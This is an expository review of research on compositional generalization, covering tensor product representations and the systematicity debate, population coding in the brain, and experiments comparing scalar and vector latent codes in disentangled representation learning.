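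The objection looks weaker if we replace the object role (1, 1) with (0, 1). The columns for "cats chase dogs" then become (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vectors for "cats" and "dogs", so both nouns are present by anyone's standard. A fixed multiplication turns the old grid into the new one, and the next layer of the network can include that multiplication in its weights. A network with the old grid and a network with the new one can therefore behave identically on every input, and it would be odd if "cats" had causal powers in one and none in the other. Smolensky and colleagues also describe an intervention that shows a constituent is a cause in the ordinary experimental sense. The intervention used a trained network that turned commands into actions. When researchers subtracted the vector for "twice" from the network's code for "jump twice" and added the vector for "thrice", the network produced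 three jumps.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition. For example, the same grid is the sum of (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) and (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1). Guarini (1996) replied in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* that a given TPR system has a fixed set of roles. With the subject and object roles above, "cats" and "dogs" are the only fillers that produce this grid. He added that a classical system relies on similar information, since the letters of "Jack loves Jill" alone don't rule out splitting it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill".

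These replies raise the other half of the dilemma, because if a TPR is as good as a row of boxes with symbols in them, it may simply be a classical system built out of neurons. Guarini denied this, arguing that an implementation requires a complete and exact description at the level of symbols, while Smolensky's networks have an exact description only at the level of units. Blends such as the half-and-half "t" support him, because no string of ordinary symbols describes them. But it seems fair to call a network an implementation if it only stores and rearranges exact codes for whole words.

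Finally, Fodor and McLaughlin repeated the earlier demand that the architecture guarantee systematicity. They argued that Smolensky could wire a network to be systematic, but that nothing in connectionist architecture required him to. Guarini accepted this objection for connectionist networks in general but rejected it for TPR networks, in which any filler can combine with any role. Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis were correct.

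*Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion holds despite Smolensky's counterexample, and Fodor (1997) still rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. Fodor and McLaughlin's point about the guarantee still partly applies to networks that learn, because training might not give "cats" the same vector in every role, as a designer can.

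### Getting networks to learn it

Smolensky and colleagues tested whether built-in binding helps with the copying task in which no digit appears in its matching position during training. They trained each of three networks 100 times and counted how many runs learned to copy every five-digit sequence. An LSTM, an older design that reads sequences one item at a time, never did. A transformer, the design behind current language models, succeeded in about a third of its runs, and a transformer with built-in tensor-product binding succeeded in over two-thirds.

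Another of their examples is a TPR network that answered questions about short artificial stories. Some characters' names appeared in only a fraction of the question types during training. The smaller this fraction, the more the network outperformed the previous best system.

In *Training Neural Networks to Encode Symbols Enables Combinatorial Generalization*, Vankov and Bowers (2019) kept the network's design the same but trained it to output a symbolic description along with its answer. The description used a format called VARS, the vector approach to representing symbols. VARS has several slots that can each hold any symbol, and a separate grid for each position in a relation. Suppose "Mary" is in slot 2, "John" in slot 3 and "loves" in slot 4. To encode "John loves Mary", the network activates row 4, column 3 of the first grid, which marks John as the lover, and row 4, column 2 of the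 second grid, which marks Mary as the loved one. An extra input assigned symbols to slots at random on each trial, so that no symbol became tied to one slot.

In the first experiment, an LSTM received three words with their roles, for example "dog" as subject, "eat" as verb and "steak" as patient (the thing acted on). It then had to name the word in a given role. The experiment used ten words, and training left out one pairing of word and role, such as "dog" as subject. That left 5,400 sequences for training and 600 for the test. Over 100 runs, the ordinary network averaged 30% on the test, while the same network with the VARS task averaged 74%. The VARS descriptions were correct 93% of the time.

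The second experiment used pictures of three coloured shapes, one above another. Two of them shared either a colour or a shape, and the network had to locate the odd one out. Green objects appeared in training, but never as the odd one out. In the test the odd one out was always green, and guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image network alone | 29% |
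| VGG 16, a network pretrained on photographs | 24% |
| Image network with VARS slots but no binding | 34% |
| Image network with full VARS | 99% |

Vankov and Bowers concluded that the improvement came from encoding structure and not merely from filling slots, but their control does not quite establish this. In the control, which left out the binding information, the extra output consisted only of the words "top", "middle" and "bottom" in slots that the random input had specified, so the network could produce it without using the picture. In the full version, the extra output described which object differed from the other two, which is the correct answer in another format. Training the network to output its answer twice in some other way might have worked too.

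A smaller problem is that Vankov and Bowers stopped training in the first experiment once accuracy on the test combinations stopped improving, which may have inflated the 74%. This doesn't explain the gap, because the ordinary network had the same advantage, and it scored only 27% when they let it train for the full period. The second experiment used a fixed amount of training.

The study weakened the claim that a network needs special mechanisms to handle new combinations, at least on small tasks like these. Vankov and Bowers were careful not to say that it refuted symbolic theories of the mind. To use the method, someone must supply a correct symbolic description for every training example, which ordinary text and photographs don't come with.

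### Concepts as vectors

Piantadosi and colleagues make a much broader claim, that human concepts are vectors in a space of perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. They see this as compatible with symbolic theories because vectors can encode symbolic structures. They think a vector theory can keep what symbolic theories explain and also explain what those theories struggle with.

Much of what vectors add to a symbolic structure is the ability to represent degrees of category membership, where a symbol such as "bird" either applies or doesn't. The vector for "robin" can lie closer to "bird" than the vector for "penguin" does. People also treat membership as graded. They are quicker to accept that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, and they show similar effects even for strictly defined concepts such as "even number". Directions in the vector space can also represent relations, so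 that adding the difference between "cars" and "car" to "apple" gives roughly "apples". Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that this arithmetic has known flaws as a model of human analogies.

They also propose that a single stored vector serves many tasks. One transformation of the vector for "dog" would yield a dog's features, another its similarity to other animals, and another a definition in words. What someone learned in one task could improve the others. No single word means "items you'd take from your home in a fire", but the phrase can have a vector in the same space as "accordion".

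The numbers in such a vector mean nothing by themselves. Piantadosi and colleagues compare them to fractions in a computer that has only whole numbers. The computer can store a/b as the pair (a, b) and add two pairs by the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd). The first number in a pair is the numerator only because of how the rule uses it. In the same way, a vector would mean "dog" because of what the mind's operations do with it. This account of meaning is reasonable, but it applies equally well to symbols, so it is not a reason to prefer vectors.

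Piantadosi and colleagues draw their evidence from several kinds of model. Word vectors capture similarity, vector symbolic architectures handle structure, and language models produce definitions, but they acknowledge that no single model does everything people do with concepts. Since vector symbolic architectures can encode entire programming languages, vectors could almost certainly represent any concept. It is harder to determine which vectors and operations people use. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that binding "cause" to its arguments could be as simple as adding the vectors, but then lightning causing a fire would have the same code as a fire causing lightning.

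Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge a more serious difficulty, which is that similarity and binding need different vectors. Similarity judgments require "cat" and "dog" to be close together, while many vector symbolic architectures rely on random vectors that are far apart. In the earlier example with 100 pairs in vectors of 10,000 numbers, the system would practically never confuse two unrelated words. But if the vectors for "cat" and "dog" had a match score of 0.9, it would mistake one for the other about once in 80 tries. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that each task might use its own projection of the shared vector, which could keep "cat" and "dog" close for similarity judgments and far apart for binding. They leave the details to future work.

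## Population coding in the brain and in networks

The proposal to give each concept several numbers instead of one comes partly from neuroscience. Yang and colleagues support it by citing population coding, in which many cells together represent a value that no single cell specifies. The classic demonstration involves arm movements.

### The direction of a reach

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained rhesus monkeys to hold down a central button and then reach for whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. Meanwhile they recorded single cells in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. Of the 282 cells, 224 followed a simple rule. Each fired fastest for reaches in one direction, its preferred direction, and more slowly the further the reach turned away from it:

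firing rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the reach and the preferred direction, b is the middle of the cell's range, and k is how far the rate rises or falls from there. One cell had b = 17.4 and k = 17.3, so its rate ran from about 35 impulses a second down to almost none. The rate of one such cell gives little information about the direction of a reach. A rate of 26 fits every reach 60 degrees from the cell's preferred direction, and in three dimensions those reaches form a cone.

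The researchers therefore drew an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction. The arrow's length was the cell's firing rate minus b, and it pointed backwards if the result was negative. The sum of all the arrows is the population vector. On average it pointed 15.8 degrees away from the true reach direction, and with only 12 cells the error rose to about 30 degrees.

Four cells on a flat surface are enough to show the method. Suppose each fires at 10 + 8 cos θ.

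| Direction of reach | Cell preferring 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 16.9 | 14 | 3.1 | 6 |
| 150° | 3.1 | 14 | 16.9 | 6 |
| 90° | 10 | 18 | 10 | 2 |

For the reach at 30 degrees, the cells preferring 0 and 180 degrees partly cancel, leaving 16.93 − 3.07 = 13.86 along the horizontal axis. The other two leave 14 − 6 = 8 along the vertical axis. Combining these gives an arrow that points to 30 degrees, although no cell prefers that direction.

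The population vector can also give the direction of a movement that hasn't started. When monkeys had to wait up to three seconds before reaching, the vector computed during the wait already matched the direction of the coming reach.

### Two directions at once

Now suppose the same four cells have to represent 30 and 150 degrees together, and their responses simply add. The rates become 20, 28, 20 and 12, and the population vector points to 90 degrees. If the baseline of 10 counts only once, the rates are 10, 18, 10 and 2, exactly the response to a single reach at 90 degrees. No decoder could tell the two cases apart. Adding more cells of this kind doesn't help either, because the two cosine curves always add up to a third:

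cos(p − 30°) + cos(p − 150°) = cos(p − 90°)

where p is any cell's preferred direction.

Narrower tuning would help. *Information processing with population codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2000) describes the standard model, in which a cell's average response is typically a bell curve. If the curves are narrow enough, 30 and 150 degrees produce two separate humps of activity across the population. But a readout that extracts one value would still miss that there are two. Zemel, Dayan and Pouget (1998) noted that most work on reading out population codes had looked for a single value, and instead treated the activity as a probability distribution over the quantity. Under that interpretation, two humps might mean that the value is either 30 or 150, rather than that both are present.

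Even when the humps are clear, nothing indicates which of the two humps for direction belongs with which of the two for colour. This is the binding problem. One old hypothesis is that cells representing the same object fire in synchrony. *Neural correlations, population coding and computation* (Averbeck, Latham and Pouget, 2006) describes a test in which recordings were shuffled between trials to destroy any synchrony. Shuffling removed little of the information about whether two features belonged to the same object. This counts against the hypothesis, but only for pairs of cells, and Averbeck and colleagues warn that effects too small to notice in pairs can be large in populations.

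The brain can represent several positions at once. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded cells in people chasing virtual prey with a joystick. Cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, responded to a mix of the positions of the player, the prey and a predator, and to where the player was looking. Codes can share cells and stay distinct if each occupies its own directions in the space of possible activity. Role vectors keep items distinct in the same way in a tensor product, so a population code needs something like roles, as well as more cells, to keep two items apart.

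### What the extra cells are good for

An obvious benefit is protection against noise. According to Averbeck and colleagues, the same pattern of activity never occurs twice, even when the stimulus is the same. If each cell's noise is independent, averaging over n similar cells divides the noise by √n, so 100 cells cut it to a tenth. Real noise is correlated, which limits the gain. If every pair has a correlation of c, the noise that remains after averaging, as a share of one cell's noise, is

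√(c + (1 − c)/n)

With a correlation of c = 0.1 between cells, averaging 100 cells cuts the noise only to about a third of a single cell's, and adding more cells can't reduce it below about 32%. In a fuller model by Averbeck and colleagues, correlations of at most 0.1 hardly affect the information in two cells but reduce the information in a population of about 2,000 almost 25-fold. Other patterns of correlation can increase the information, so the precision of a code doesn't depend only on the number of cells.

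Population codes also extend smoothly to new values. In a preliminary study, Georgopoulos and colleagues had monkeys move between lights at the corners of a square, which gave four new starting points and eight new directions. The population vector from 88 cells still predicted the direction of movement well. This is expected from cosine tuning, because the formula gives a firing rate for every angle. The result is good evidence of interpolation, but not of compositional generalization.

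A population vector is also easy to read out, because it is a weighted sum of firing rates, which one layer of an artificial network can compute. Each cell's average rate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the movement's three coordinates, so three numbers determine the average activity of all 224 cells. The code is spread over many units but has only three dimensions. Apart from its resistance to noise, it holds no more than a code with one number for each coordinate.

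### Mixed selectivity and abstract codes

Cells elsewhere in the brain often respond to several unrelated things, such as an image, the current task and the expected reward. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. It can be linear, meaning that the contributions of the features add up, or nonlinear, as in a cell that fires for red squares but not for other red things or other squares. Nonlinear mixing adds dimensions to the code. This lets a simple readout make more distinctions, but it can also spoil generalization, as a network of three units shows:

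| Object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | 1 | g |

With only the first two units, the objects form the corners of a square in a plane. A readout that thresholds a weighted sum can pick out the red objects or the squares, but not "red square or green circle", because no straight line separates those two corners from the other two. The third unit lifts the red square off the plane. With g = 0.5, unit 1 + unit 2 − 4 × unit 3 equals 0 for the red square and the green circle and 1 for the other two objects, so the readout can separate the two pairs.

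The next test is whether a colour readout trained only on squares also works on circles. The natural readout follows the line from the green square to the red square, so it computes unit 1 + g × unit 3, with its threshold halfway between the two squares' scores, at (1 + g²)/2. A red circle scores 1. With g = 0.5 the threshold is 0.625, and the readout correctly classifies the circle as red. With g = 2 the threshold is 2.5, and it classifies the circle as green. A little mixing therefore allows both the extra distinction and the generalization, but a lot of mixing prevents the generalization.

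In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues looked for this compromise in monkeys. They call a variable abstract if a linear readout of it trained under some conditions still works under others. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials, the context changed without warning, which changed the correct responses and the rewards for all four images. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways.

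Just before each image appeared, readouts could learn most of these 35 splits from activity in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Their average accuracy was 70% to 75%, higher than a code with separate, purely additive parts for context, reward and action would allow. But context and reward were also abstract in all three areas, so the brain seems to use codes somewhat like the one with g = 0.5. The geometry also changed over time. After the image appeared, a readout trained on every condition could identify the context from activity in one of the prefrontal areas with about 90% accuracy, but a readout tested on conditions left out of its training did no better than chance.

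Bernardi and colleagues also found that context was significantly less abstract on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, with the measure of abstraction falling by about 7 to 11 percentage points. The accuracy of ordinary context decoding fell by about 5 to 7 points, but this estimate was much noisier and the change was not significant. The contrast between the two measures is therefore weaker than the significance results alone suggest.

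Other researchers put more weight on nonlinear mixing. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) cites evidence linking the extra dimensions from this mixing to performance on complex tasks, and argues that mixed codes are also more reliable, regardless of the type of readout. The amount of nonlinear mixing remains uncertain, since *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found only a limited amount in either area.

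Training can also produce abstract codes in artificial networks. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. Readouts from its last hidden layer could learn all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four, but only the two trained distinctions were abstract.

### New combinations of rules

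In the experiment with the four images, only the readout was tested on new conditions. The monkeys had already seen all eight conditions many times. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022), Ito, Klinger and colleagues gave people combinations that were new to them. Each of the 64 tasks combined one of four logical rules (such as "both" or "either"), one of four sensory rules (such as "red" or "vertical") and one of four rules about which finger to use. People practised four tasks that together covered all 12 rules, then scored 84% on the new tasks, compared with 88% on the practised ones and 25% for guessing.

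Brain scans let the researchers ask whether switching a rule changed the activity in the same way whatever the other rules were. If the change from "either" to "both" is identical for "red" and "vertical", then

v(both, vertical) = v(either, vertical) + v(both, red) − v(either, red)

and the code for one combination follows from three others. Ito and colleagues measured how parallel these changes were on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the regions with significant results, the averages were 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for finger rules. These values are above chance but far from 1, and since brain scans are noisy, it's hard to say how parallel the underlying codes are.

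They then trained an artificial network, with two hidden layers of 128 units, on four of the tasks and tested it on the other 60.

| Earlier training | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Single rules | 58% |
| Pairs of rules | 87% |

The network had the same width each time, so having many units was not enough. Earlier training on the parts made the difference, although the last network had also been trained to combine some of them. In another version, trained on both single rules and pairs, accuracy on untrained tasks rose with how parallel the codes were (a correlation of 0.88). Ito and colleagues conclude that the parallel codes directly helped the network generalize. That may be right, but two things that both improve with training will correlate even if neither causes the other. The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills* describes a similar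 result from Driscoll and colleagues, whose network reused learned components when a new task resembled earlier ones but did poorly without relevant training.

In Liang, Klein-Flugge and Summerfield (2025), *Neural Mechanism of Compositional Generalization*, people learned to use pictures to find hidden treasure. One feature of the picture, such as its shape, gave the horizontal position and another, such as its colour, gave the vertical position. Of the 56 participants, 41 could locate treasure for combinations held out of training. In these people, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fitted an additive code, in which a cyan crab is roughly "cyan" plus "crab". Addition is enough when each picture has one colour and one shape, but not for sentences, where order matters. The analysis focused on the people who succeeded, so it is unclear whether the other 15 lacked such a code.

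Recordings from single cells give a finer picture of how the parts of a task might be reused. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained monkeys to switch between three tasks:

| Task | Judge | Respond by looking along |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Axis 1 |
| C1 | Colour | Axis 1 |
| C2 | Colour | Axis 2 |

C1 combines the judgment from C2 with the responses from S1. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a readout trained on colour during C2 and one trained on responses during S1 both worked during C1. A subspace here is the set of directions in the space of activity that carries one kind of information. During C1, activity in the shared colour subspace predicted later activity in the response subspace for axis 1 but not axis 2. The brain thus seems to send the same colour code to whichever response the task requires.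 The response code carried over between tasks in every region tested, but the colour code carried over much less well outside the prefrontal cortex.

The monkeys had trained on all three tasks, so the experiment shows reuse but doesn't test whether they could succeed on an unseen combination. Studies of people come closer to testing this. According to the review *Cognitive Control*, people can follow new combinations of familiar rules correctly on the first trial, and decoders that read rules from prefrontal brain scans generalize between familiar and new tasks.

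Sharing may also depend on what the tasks demand. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) reports on 20 artificial networks, each trained on five kinds of choice. The networks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of the tasks and a nearly perpendicular one for the fifth, which required remembering options shown one after another. Overlap is not always an advantage. Menghi, Johnston and colleagues, in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025), found that people trained on tasks with similar structures did worse than people trained on dissimilar ones. One possible explanation is that similar codes interfere with each other.

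### Where the analogy breaks

Yang and colleagues use population coding as an argument for wider codes, while Liang, Qian and colleagues copied its design by building rows of bump-tuned units by hand. Widening a latent and training it does not by itself produce such units. As with the two grids for "cats chase dogs", a network can scramble its latent and undo the scrambling in the next layer without changing its outputs, so training for correct outputs alone does not favour overlapping bumps over any other arrangement. The network might use one of ten available numbers for colour and leave the other nine unused. The penalty in a variational autoencoder even works against a population code, because it encourages the numbers to vary independently, and units that all follow the same direction of movement are far from independent.

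Averaging over a population reduces noise in only some artificial networks. A variational autoencoder adds random noise to its latent during training, so spreading a value over several units can reduce the effect of that noise. Many other networks compute the same latent every time they receive the same input, so they have no such noise to average out.

Artificial networks also have no typical tuning to compare with the brain's. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the units in a simulated network with random internal connections showed mixed selectivity. In the trained network in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, each of four kinds of mixing appeared in about 11% to 22% of units. The two papers define mixing differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable,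 but they make it risky to assume that a network's units resemble cortical cells just because the network has many units.

The analogy also extends a result about directions to concepts in general. Georgopoulos and colleagues suggested using similar measures for other variables "with vectorial attributes", such as the direction in which something moves. The average of several directions is usually another direction, but averaging a cube, a sphere and a chair gives no particular shape. A population vector for shape would therefore also need an account of what lies between the known shapes.

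## One number or a vector per concept: the experiments

Researchers had expected disentangled codes to help with new combinations, but two groups tested this in 2021 and 2022 and found no such benefit. The codes they tested had one number per factor. The proposal to give each concept several numbers followed these results.

### Squares on the right

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained variational autoencoders to redraw images from a latent of ten numbers. They varied the penalty that encourages disentanglement, so some networks had entangled latents and others had fairly disentangled ones. For an easy test, they divided the range of each of the five dSprites factors into three, which gives 3⁵ = 243 cells, and left one cell out of training. That cell contained small ellipses in one corner of the image, at a limited range of angles,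 and every network could redraw them.

In a harder test, the training images showed squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but never a square on the right. Every network failed, regardless of how disentangled its code was. Networks with less disentangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape they had seen there. On Shapes3D, the networks again passed the easy test and failed the hard one.

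Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true value of each factor as a single number. The decoder still could not draw a square on the right. Even a perfectly disentangled scalar code is therefore not enough for drawing new combinations, at least with decoders like these. They concluded that the networks had passed the easy test by relying on similar training images.

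Montero, Bowers and colleagues showed in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) that encoders fail too. Even when they trained an encoder to output the true factor values, it placed unseen combinations too close to combinations from training. But networks succeeded when the missing combinations paired floor colours with wall colours. The floor and the wall occupy different pixels, so a network can learn the two colours separately, whereas shape and position jointly determine what each pixel shows. A model with both discrete and continuous latents also failed on shape and position. The difficulty therefore seems to depend on how the factors interact in the image, and changing the format of the code may not remove it.

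### Ten symbols against ten numbers

Xu and colleagues compared autoencoders with pairs of networks that communicate in symbols. They trained each system on unlabelled images, froze it, and trained linear probes on 500 labelled images to predict the factors. Then they tested the probes on new combinations of those factors. They scored the probes, not the drawings, by accuracy and by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

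The probes read from three places: a layer before the code, the code itself, and the vector the network computes from the code just before drawing. These are the results for dSprites, with accuracy first and R² second. The autoencoder had no penalty on its latent, which was usually the best setting.

| Where the probe reads | Code of ten numbers | Code of up to ten symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Before the code | 84.3%, 0.84 | 90.6%, 0.85 |
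| The code itself | 71.0%, 0.63 | 38.8%, 0.10 |
| After the code | 97.9%, 0.74 | 99.9%, 0.98 |

The raw symbols did much worse than the raw numbers. Xu and colleagues expected this, because a linear probe reads a sequence of symbols poorly. The symbol system did better when the probe read the representation after the code, especially on R², but in both systems that representation was a long vector of continuous numbers. The experiment therefore shows that passing information through symbols can lead a network to form a more readable vector, but not that symbols are the better format.

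Some of the advantage also depends on the type of probe. When Xu and colleagues used decision trees, which can follow curved relationships, the gap in R² after the code shrank from 0.24 to 0.08. Features of the symbol system other than discreteness also helped. On a second dataset, the system did worse when every message had the same length, and worse still when the sender always chose its most likely symbol instead of sampling at random.

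For the autoencoders, a stronger penalty generally raised the disentanglement scores and lowered the probes' scores. On dSprites, four standard disentanglement measures correlated either negatively or not at all with the probes' success.

It is less clear whether the probes' scores measure compositional generalization. Xu and colleagues also ran the probes on images that the network had seen in training but the probe had not. With the ten-number code, accuracy was 70.9% on these familiar combinations and 71.0% on new ones. With the vector after the symbols, it was 99.99% and 99.94%. New combinations were barely harder than familiar ones for either system. The probe on the ten numbers got only 73% even on the 500 labelled images it had learned from, so it decoded the numbers poorly whether or not the combination was new.

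### From scalars to vectors

Yang and colleagues suspected that the scalar format was to blame for the earlier results. They built a scalar version and a vector version of each of four existing methods. Two of the methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, are variational autoencoders with a penalty on total correlation, which measures how much the numbers in the latent depend on one another. The third, SAE, relies on the structure of its decoder instead of this penalty. The fourth, VCT, is a transformer that already represents each image as a set of vectors.

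In the two variational autoencoders, the encoder normally outputs one number for each factor, plus a noise level. Yang and colleagues made it output D numbers per factor with a shared noise level. They then had to redefine the penalty, because the numbers within one vector are supposed to work together. For β-TCVAE they used

(TC₁ + TC₂ + … + TC_D) / D

where TC₁ is the total correlation among the first numbers of all the vectors, TC₂ the total correlation among the second numbers, and so on. This is only an approximation. It does not directly discourage the first number for colour from depending on the second number for shape. FactorVAE estimates total correlation with a second network, which in the new version looked at all the vectors together. SAE needed only a vector in place of each number. For VCT, the researchers went the other way and added small networks that squeezed each vector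 into a single number.

They tested all eight versions on Shapes3D and on MPI3D, whose images show a robot arm holding an object and vary in seven factors. As in the study by Xu and colleagues, they trained each version on a random tenth of the images and the probes on 500 labels. They ran each version 15 times on each dataset, with five random starting points for each of three random splits.

The table also reports DCI, a measure of disentanglement. To compute it, researchers train a predictor for each factor and record how much it relies on each part of the code. A part that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a part that matters equally for all factors scores 0. With six factors, a part shared equally between two of them scores 1 − log₆2, or about 0.61. The DCI score is a weighted average of the parts' scores.

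| Dataset and method | R², scalar → vector | Accuracy, scalar → vector | DCI, scalar → vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, FactorVAE | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.39 → 0.96 | 0.44 → 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, β-TCVAE | 0.45 → 0.87 | 0.47 → 0.98 | 0.65 → 0.31 |
| Shapes3D, SAE | 0.72 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.87 → 0.63 |
| Shapes3D, VCT | 0.56 → 0.91 | 0.58 → 0.80 | 0.86 → 0.85 |
| MPI3D, FactorVAE | 0.30 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.71 | 0.21 → 0.16 |
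| MPI3D, β-TCVAE | 0.32 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.78 | 0.27 → 0.11 |
| MPI3D, SAE | 0.55 → 0.87 | 0.77 → 0.88 | 0.47 → 0.33 |
| MPI3D, VCT | 0.39 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.47 → 0.48 |

The vector version had higher R² and accuracy in every row. Many of the differences are far larger than the variation between runs, so the improvement is real and does not depend on one particular design.

Yang and colleagues report an average increase of 51% on Shapes3D for the three methods they converted to vectors. Their results don't give that figure, whether it means percentage points or a relative increase. Averaged over R² and accuracy, the three methods rise from 0.565 to 0.937, a gain of 37 percentage points or a relative increase of about 66%.

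### Are vectors the key?

The vector versions differ from the scalar ones in at least two ways. Each concept has its own vector, and the latent as a whole can hold more information. Yang and colleagues call this capacity the bandwidth of the bottleneck and think it is part of the explanation. When they tried vectors of 1, 2, 32 and 64 numbers on Shapes3D, the probes' scores rose with vector size up to 32 and dropped slightly at 64.

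They also widened a plain autoencoder, which has no mechanism for separating concepts, from 10 numbers to 20, 320 and 640. Its scores rose too. This is evidence against the claim that a vector for each concept is what matters, because the plain autoencoder had no such vectors. The disentangling methods had higher R² than the plain autoencoder but lower accuracy.

When converting the variational autoencoders, Yang and colleagues also divided the models' bell-curve penalty by D to keep it comparable with the scalar version. With 64 numbers per factor, this makes the penalty on each number 64 times weaker. Xu and colleagues had already found that weaker penalties improve the probes' scores, so some of the gain for FactorVAE and β-TCVAE may come from this change. SAE has no such penalty, so the change can't explain its gain.

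Bandwidth, in the strict sense of how many bits a code can hold, doesn't fully explain the results either. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, even the shortest messages with the smallest vocabulary could carry 56 bits, and 20 bits are enough to give every image in MPI3D its own label. Larger messages still generally did better. But ten 32-bit numbers, which can hold 320 bits, did worse after decoding than symbols carrying 80 bits. Extra capacity probably helps because it makes a readable arrangement easier to learn.

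A small example shows how. Suppose a probe has to predict the labels 1, 2 and 3 for red, orange and yellow, and the network happens to represent these colours by the numbers 0, 2 and 1. The order is wrong, so the best straight line through the three points has an R² of only 0.25. Now let the network add a second number, which is 0 for red, 0 for orange and 1 for yellow. The formula

1 + 0.5 × (first number) + 1.5 × (second number)

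gives exactly 1, 2 and 3. The first number already distinguished the three colours, and the second only made them easier to read. With enough numbers per colour, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels.

A control experiment by Yang and colleagues is consistent with this. They took the learned scalar codes and either repeated each number several times or multiplied it by a random vector. The scores did not change. For β-TCVAE, for example, R² stayed at 0.30 and accuracy at 0.56. This shows that longer codes do not score higher simply because they are longer. But a weighted sum of copies of a number is only a multiple of that number, so the copies could not help a linear probe. The control therefore does not rule out the bandwidth explanation.

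In another check, they used the true factor values as the code. With one number per factor, this ideal code had an R² of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.99, the same as an ideal vector code. One number per concept is therefore enough in principle, and the scalar networks did poorly because of the particular numbers they had learned. Xu and colleagues had also found that the true values gave perfect scores on dSprites.

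Yang and colleagues then scrambled the ideal scalar code by multiplying it by a random matrix, so that every number mixed all the factors. DCI fell from 0.99 to 0.18, but R² was still 0.99 and accuracy 1.00, because a linear probe can learn to undo the mixing. Their main test therefore does not detect this kind of entanglement, and success on it is weak evidence that a network keeps concepts in separate vectors.

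In the main results, DCI fell in six of the eight comparisons, once by only 0.01. The largest drop was for β-TCVAE on Shapes3D, from 0.65 to 0.31, which Yang and colleagues attribute to their approximate penalty. Among vector networks of the same type, better disentanglement was associated with higher accuracy but not with higher R². Their conclusion that vectors allow both good disentanglement and strong generalization fits VCT well, but it fits the converted methods less well, since most of them gained readability and lost disentanglement.

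As with dSprites, the random split makes the test easier. In MPI3D, even the rarest kind of pairing, a horizontal position with a vertical one, has about 65 training images. No pair of values is missing from training, whereas Montero and colleagues removed every training example with a square in one half of the image. The probes also didn't have to generate images, the task at which the decoder with perfect inputs failed.

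The study gives good evidence that wider learned codes make familiar factors easier to read using a few hundred labels. It doesn't show that networks with such codes still work when a whole region of combinations is missing. Liang and colleagues found that even hand-built vector codes can fail in that case.

### Later vector codes

Several later systems also represent visual factors as vectors, though their designers mostly had other goals. *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement* (2024) turns an image into a set of vectors, one per concept, which guide an image generator. Each region of the image can use the concepts relevant to it, such as the object's colour and shape.

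Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, think the choice between scalars and vectors matters less than whether each factor is confined to its own block of the code, as it is in both cases. Their method instead adds up tensor products of roles (factors such as floor colour) and fillers (values such as magenta), so that every number can carry information about every factor. Exact tensor product codes are hard to learn because few vectors qualify, so their "soft" version accepts any vector close to one. They report better disentanglement than conventional methods and better performance on later tasks with few examples. Like Yang and colleagues' results, these gains concern how easily other models can use the code.

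Korchemnyi, Kovalev and Panov (2024), in *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images*, use the related compressed binding from holographic reduced representations. They code an object as

shape ⊛ cylinder + colour ⊛ red + size ⊛ large + …

where each word stands for a vector as long as the whole code, and ⊛ binds a property to its value. The network trains on pairs of objects that differ in one property. It swaps the vectors for that property and has to redraw each object with the other's value. After training, a user can change an object's colour by replacing one vector.

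Korchemnyi and colleagues point out that measures such as DCI do not suit codes like theirs, in which no single number has meaning on its own. They propose measures that check whether changing one vector changes only one property of the redrawn image. By contrast, the earlier *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) treats the spread of one factor over several independent numbers as a possible defect, which it calls "factor disintegration". So a low score for a vector code can result from the choice of measure as well as from flaws in the code.

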